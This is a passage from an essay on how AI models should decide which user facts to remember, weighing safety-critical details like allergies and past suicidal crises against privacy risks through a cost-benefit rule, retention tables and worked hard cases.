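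A rule that protects privacy can therefore remove a fact that the user's safety depends on. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a test of whether assistants connect stored facts with indirect questions, includes a user with a tree nut allergy who asks about macarons. Standard macarons contain almond flour, but under its default settings Claude would have no note of the allergy. In another example, a user with a pending application for US permanent residence could jeopardise it by leaving the country without a document called Advance Parole. Claude never saves immigration status, so this user probably couldn't get the warning from memory even by opting in.

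Anthropic has good reason to be cautious, since a leaked record of someone's immigration status could ruin their life. But "health" is a broad category that includes both a penicillin allergy, which few people would mind a stranger knowing about, and a psychiatric history, which many would want to keep private.

### A decision rule

A better rule would compare the harm that a missing fact could do with the harm of keeping it. Over the coming year, a company should keep a fact if

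p × s × H > K

where p is the chance that an answer will depend on the fact, s is the chance that the user won't repeat it when that happens, H is the average harm if the assistant then lacks it, and K is the expected harm of keeping it. K includes leaks, mistakes and worse answers to unrelated questions.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule. One unit of harm is about as bad as a disappointing dinner suggestion. H is an average that includes the many times when a missing fact does no harm.

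| Fact | p | s | H | p × s × H | K | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 500 | 135 | 5 | Yes |
| Suicidal crisis a month ago | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 90 | 30 | Yes |
| "Ask me before you delete anything" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 50 | 36 | 2 | Yes |
| Dislikes mushrooms | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.2 | Yes, narrowly |
| A colleague is secretly looking for another job | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 | 10 | No |

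Some of these answers are much more secure than others. Keeping the allergy on record would have to be 27 times as harmful before the company should drop it, but keeping the crisis on record would only have to be three times as harmful. Nobody can estimate such harms to within a factor of three, so the rule settles the question for the allergy but not for the crisis.

A dislike of mushrooms hardly matters either way because it affects only answers about food, but some notes that look just as harmless have a large K. In Cahyono's tests, a preference for short answers made models leave out warnings on many subjects. Cahyono also cites studies in which models gave less complete answers to people who seemed less educated or less able to understand health information. A note about a user's schooling might have the same effect.

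Designers can change some of these numbers. If the assistant always asks about allergies before it discusses medicines, s for the allergy might fall from 0.3 to 0.02, which would reduce the benefit of keeping the note from 135 to 9. The note would still be worth keeping, but the question would provide most of the protection. A routine question would lower s much less for the crisis.

The formula also assumes that the assistant will use a fact it has kept. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) tested Letta, a memory system for AI agents, on 87 safety-critical questions about five patients. Letta answered 60 correctly (69%). It did worst, at 58%, on questions where the typical mistake was to leave out a constraint specific to the patient. If Ruth's assistant took her allergy into account 69% of the time, the benefit of keeping that fact would fall from 135 to about 93. That is still far above the cost, but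 a fact whose benefit was closer to its cost might no longer be worth keeping. The 69% is a rough guide at best, since it comes from one system and five patients.

### Where the rule fails

Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to forget April, and the benefit of keeping the note is still 90 and the harm 30. Under the rule, the company would keep the note against her wishes. It would be better to treat a user's decision as final and apply the rule only when the user hasn't made one. Adding the harm of overriding Ruth to K wouldn't solve the problem, because a large enough danger would still outweigh her refusal.

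Some harms also have no common unit. An allergic reaction is a physical injury, while a brother who reads about April over Ruth's shoulder takes away her choice of whom to tell. Putting both on one scale requires deciding how much privacy is worth, and the multiplication can make that decision look like a measurement.

The rule also ignores who bears the harm. If the assistant remembers that Ruth's colleague is looking for another job, Ruth benefits while he bears a risk he never agreed to. Real assistant memories do contain information about other people. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found family details, such as marital status, children and parents, in 452 of roughly 12,000 ChatGPT memories. Not all of these were secrets, but each could reveal something about a person who had never used the account.

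A company can at best estimate the average harm of keeping a fact, and that average can be badly wrong for a particular user. If a violent partner reads a woman's phone, a note that she has asked about shelters could get her killed. The company doesn't know which users are in such danger, which is a strong reason to give users a say even when keeping the fact is better on average.

Finally, the rule applies to facts one at a time. Garimella points out that seemingly minor details about each user accumulate. Ruth's workplace, her street and the time she locks up the library are fairly harmless alone, but a stalker who knew all three would know where to wait. Facts can also become more useful in combination, as the painkillers and the April conversation do.

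### Four positions

The simplest policy is to store little. If a company never stores a fact, thieves can't steal it, a court can't order the company to produce it, and the assistant can't bring it up at the wrong moment. Users then have to repeat themselves, but a good assistant can ask for most of what it needs. The policy fails when asking doesn't work, as with the crisis, and when the user gave an instruction so that she wouldn't have to repeat it. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, notes that a system that stores nothing would meet many privacy and security standards perfectly but be useless.

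Another policy is to let the user choose, which handles consent best and is what many users ask for. People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* wanted direct control over what goes into memory, and one argued that it "should be user-edited, no need for the LLM to refine." But only 25 of Dash and colleagues' 80 participants had ever explicitly asked ChatGPT to save or change a memory. Choosing well also requires foresight, but Ruth was thinking about tents in March, and she was in no state to compare retention settings in April.

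A company could instead keep a small, separate store of safety facts, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries, though these leave out allergies and users can't read them. Because the store is small and the assistant consults it only for certain requests, it reduces K without losing the facts that matter most. Its main weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as a safety fact. The store also lists things that could kill the user, so leaking it could harm her more than leaking almost any other part of her records, and it needs stronger protection than facts such as her taste in films.

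The most ambitious policy is to keep everything and restrict its use. Its great advantage is that nobody has to predict which remarks will matter later. Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system should enforce the restrictions, because a model working on a task will use whatever helps it finish, and an attacker can manipulate it. A user may also connect several agents to one memory, and if enforcement were left to the agents, the least secure one could expose her information.

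In Goel and colleagues' experiments, limits on recall reduced inappropriate disclosure but made the system less helpful. Limits on either storage or recall made it harder for attackers to plant false memories. This policy depends on systems obeying the recall limits that users set, which the tests don't yet measure. A limit can also be too broad. One of the prompts that Pulipaka and colleagues wrote for PersistBench forbids any mention of health from memory, which would block the warning about amoxicillin. However well the restrictions work, the company still holds all the data, which a thief could steal or a court could demand.

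The best policy is probably for the assistant to keep a small store of safety facts, asking for consent when the user mentions one, and to let her settings govern ordinary memory. When Ruth mentions penicillin, the assistant could ask, "Shall I keep that for questions about medicines?" She can answer in a second, while she has the fact in mind, without also having to let the assistant save her politics. These questions would interrupt her only a few times a year, because few remarks concern a lasting danger. The assistant doesn't need to ask about a standing instruction, because by giving it she has already asked the assistant to remember it.

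### A framework from mental health care

People who design mental health apps face the hardest version of this problem, because almost everything their users say is sensitive. Jewell, McAlister and colleagues, in *From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity*, object that most such apps use memory to make conversations feel familiar. An app can remember that someone often talks about stress at work without registering whether the stress has got worse over the past month. They propose four types of memory, each with its own rules:

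| Type | What it holds | An example for Ruth | How it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Events with a date | "In April, said she had thought of suicide" | Older events count for less |
| Pattern | Tendencies that recur across sessions | "Sleeps badly when work is busy" | Contradictory evidence weakens it or retires it |
| Semantic | Stable background | "School librarian, has a brother" | The app checks it with her periodically |
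| State-responsive | Her condition right now | "Sounds hopeless tonight" | It ends with the session unless someone justifies keeping it |

Signs of acute danger in the current conversation take priority over the other three types, more so when the signs are specific and severe. If a user who cares for a sick parent mentions being tired, the app can draw on what it knows about her family. If she says she wants to die, it should focus on immediate support and treat her history as background.

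The rules for patterns would prevent some of the errors ChatGPT made when it turned passing symptoms into permanent traits. A pattern starts as a candidate and becomes established only after it has recurred in several sessions, with more than one source of evidence, so one bad week of sleep could not become "has depression". The user's own reports count for more than the model's inferences.

The framework is less clear about a disclosure like Ruth's. Jewell and colleagues list disclosures and episodes of distress as episodic memories, which last. But they also hold that keeping any part of a person's momentary state after the session needs its own justification, and that the app shouldn't treat it as just another episodic memory. "In April, said she had thought of suicide" is both an event and a state, so a developer following the framework could either keep the note for years or delete it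 that night. The decision rule at least gives the developer a way to choose.

Jewell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the framework improves anyone's care. Several of them have professional or financial ties to Yuna, the app they use to illustrate it. They want clinicians to review continuously what the system treats as a pattern or a sign of danger, but a general assistant like Ruth's has no clinician to do this.

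*MACBT* (2026) describes a related system that supports cognitive behavioural therapy and keeps structured records of a client's distorted patterns of thinking and of which techniques have worked. On a scale from 0 to 3, continuity between sessions scored 0.87 without memory, 1.48 with a general summary and 2.38 with the structured records. The summary lost details about particular patterns that the system needed to plan its next steps. This is some evidence for keeping different kinds of fact in different forms, but it doesn't test Jewell and colleagues' four types.

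### How long each kind of fact should last

*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sorts facts about a person into eleven categories that fade at different rates. Each category has a half-life, the time it takes for a fact's weight in the ranking to halve if nothing else affects it. The half-life is 19 days for identity and relationships, 12 for health, 6 for preferences and 4 for practical arrangements such as a flight time. Deadlines gain weight as they approach and then expire. The system also distinguishes plans from changes, so "thinking about moving to London" doesn't replace "lives in Istanbul", but "moved to London" does.

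Mullick and Tüzün tested whether the categories mattered by swapping them for general rules about expiry and replacement. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but the share with invented content doubled from 12% to 24%. Sorting facts by kind therefore seems to help mainly by making the assistant invent less.

These half-lives would suit Ruth's allergy poorly. The system treats chronic conditions much like facts about identity, but at a half-life of 19 days, a remark that nobody had used for 60 days would keep only about 11% of its weight, and at the ordinary rate for health it would keep 3%. Fading affects only the ranking, and the system partly compensates by fetching every fact in the category that a question seems to concern. Still, people rarely repeat an allergy, and in Zhu and colleagues' study a passing mention of one was already passed over in favor of shopping lists. The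 assistant should keep facts about lasting dangers at full weight and check now and then that they are still true.

A crisis note needs an end date, and the decision rule can suggest one. Suppose the benefit of the April note starts at 90 and halves every four months as Ruth recovers. After about six months it falls below 30, the expected harm from keeping the note in ordinary memory. If a separate store with tighter access cut that harm to 10, the note would be worth keeping for about a year. Better protection therefore justifies keeping the note longer, although these figures are only illustrations and clinicians would have to set the real period.

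| Kind of fact | Keep it? | For how long | When to reconfirm | Who can see it | What may trigger its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy or other lasting medical danger | Yes, if she agrees when she mentions it | Until she removes it | Yearly, and before anyone relies on a claim that it has gone | The user | Questions about medicines, food or treatment |
| Past suicidal crisis | Yes, as a dated note, unless she objects | Six months to a year; longer after an attempt, if she agrees | Each time it matters, by asking how she is now | The user, after an identity check | New signs of distress, or requests that involve a means of suicide |
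| Standing instruction | Yes, word for word | Until she withdraws it | When the task or project changes | The user and every agent that acts for her | The action it restricts |
| Assistant's commitment | Yes, with its trigger | Until the assistant keeps it or she cancels it | If her circumstances change | The user | The date or event it names |
| Food preference | If ordinary memory is on | A year after she last mentions it | When she chooses something that contradicts it | The user | Questions about food |
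| Third person's secret | No | The current conversation | Never | Nobody, once the notes are written | Nothing in later conversations |

The visibility column leaves out the company's staff, who should need a specific reason to read any of these facts. The last row has an exception for facts that protect the third person. If Ruth often cooks for a nephew with a nut allergy, the assistant can keep "no nuts when cooking for family" without storing his name or medical history.

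### Five difficult cases

**A deleted disclosure.** In autumn, Ruth deletes the April conversation. Gemini would stop using what she said in it, while Claude would keep any memory made from it until she deleted that too. Each rule is wrong for some deletions. If Ruth deleted the camping chat to tidy up, she probably wouldn't want to lose the note about her allergy. When she deletes a chat, the product should show her the notes made from it and ask which to delete. If she doesn't answer, it should delete a crisis note, because deleting the conversation suggests she wants the crisis forgotten. It could keep the allergy note, which she separately agreed to.

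If Ruth's brother uses her laptop and types, "I take amoxicillin all the time," the system might conclude that she is no longer allergic. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini can mix people up in this way, for example by deciding that a user likes heavy metal because he bought concert tickets for his brother. Adding a warning by mistake usually does less harm than removing one, so the system should never clear an allergy without asking Ruth by name. The table's rule for the crisis note works less well. Only Ruth is allowed to see the note, but the assistant can't tell who is typing, so even a gentle question about April could reveal it to her brother. If several people seem to use an account, the assistant should ask only the general question about whether strong painkillers might be unsafe, without mentioning April.

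**A private chat.** Suppose Ruth asks about the amoxicillin in a temporary chat. She might want the assistant to save nothing from the conversation, to use nothing it already knows, or both. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose whether a temporary chat can use existing memories, but only before the chat starts. If Ruth blocks them, the assistant has to ask about allergies. If she mentions thoughts of suicide for the first time in such a chat, the assistant would normally keep a note unless she objected, under the table's rule for a past crisis. But she has already objected by choosing a private chat, so the assistant should keep no note, tell her that it won't know about this next time, and offer to help her write down a plan that she can keep herself.

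An assistant can mistake a joke for a fact. After a long day, Ruth writes, "If the catalogue crashes again I'm jumping off the roof." Dash and colleagues found that 84% of ChatGPT's memories were directly grounded in what the user had said, but checking for grounding can't catch this error, because she did say it. Under Jewell and colleagues' rule for patterns, the assistant would wait for the remark to recur, which would be too slow if she meant it. The assistant should ask, "Are you joking, or are you having thoughts of suicide?" and save nothing if she was joking and nothing else suggests danger. If it does make a note, her exact words would help a later model recognise the joke, whereas a summary such as "expressed suicidal intent" would hide it.

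Three years later, Ruth has long been well and the crisis note has expired. But if the product can still search her old chats, a question about painkillers could bring up the April conversation about her crisis. An expiry date therefore also has to cover anything the system inferred from that conversation, such as "be careful with medicines", and the conversation itself, at least for searches. The company doesn't have to delete the chat, which Ruth may want to reread one day.

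Some people want a warning to last long after they have recovered. Someone who stopped using opioids ten years ago may still want every assistant to steer her away from them. She could let the record of her opioid use expire and keep a standing instruction, "don't suggest opioids", without giving the reason.
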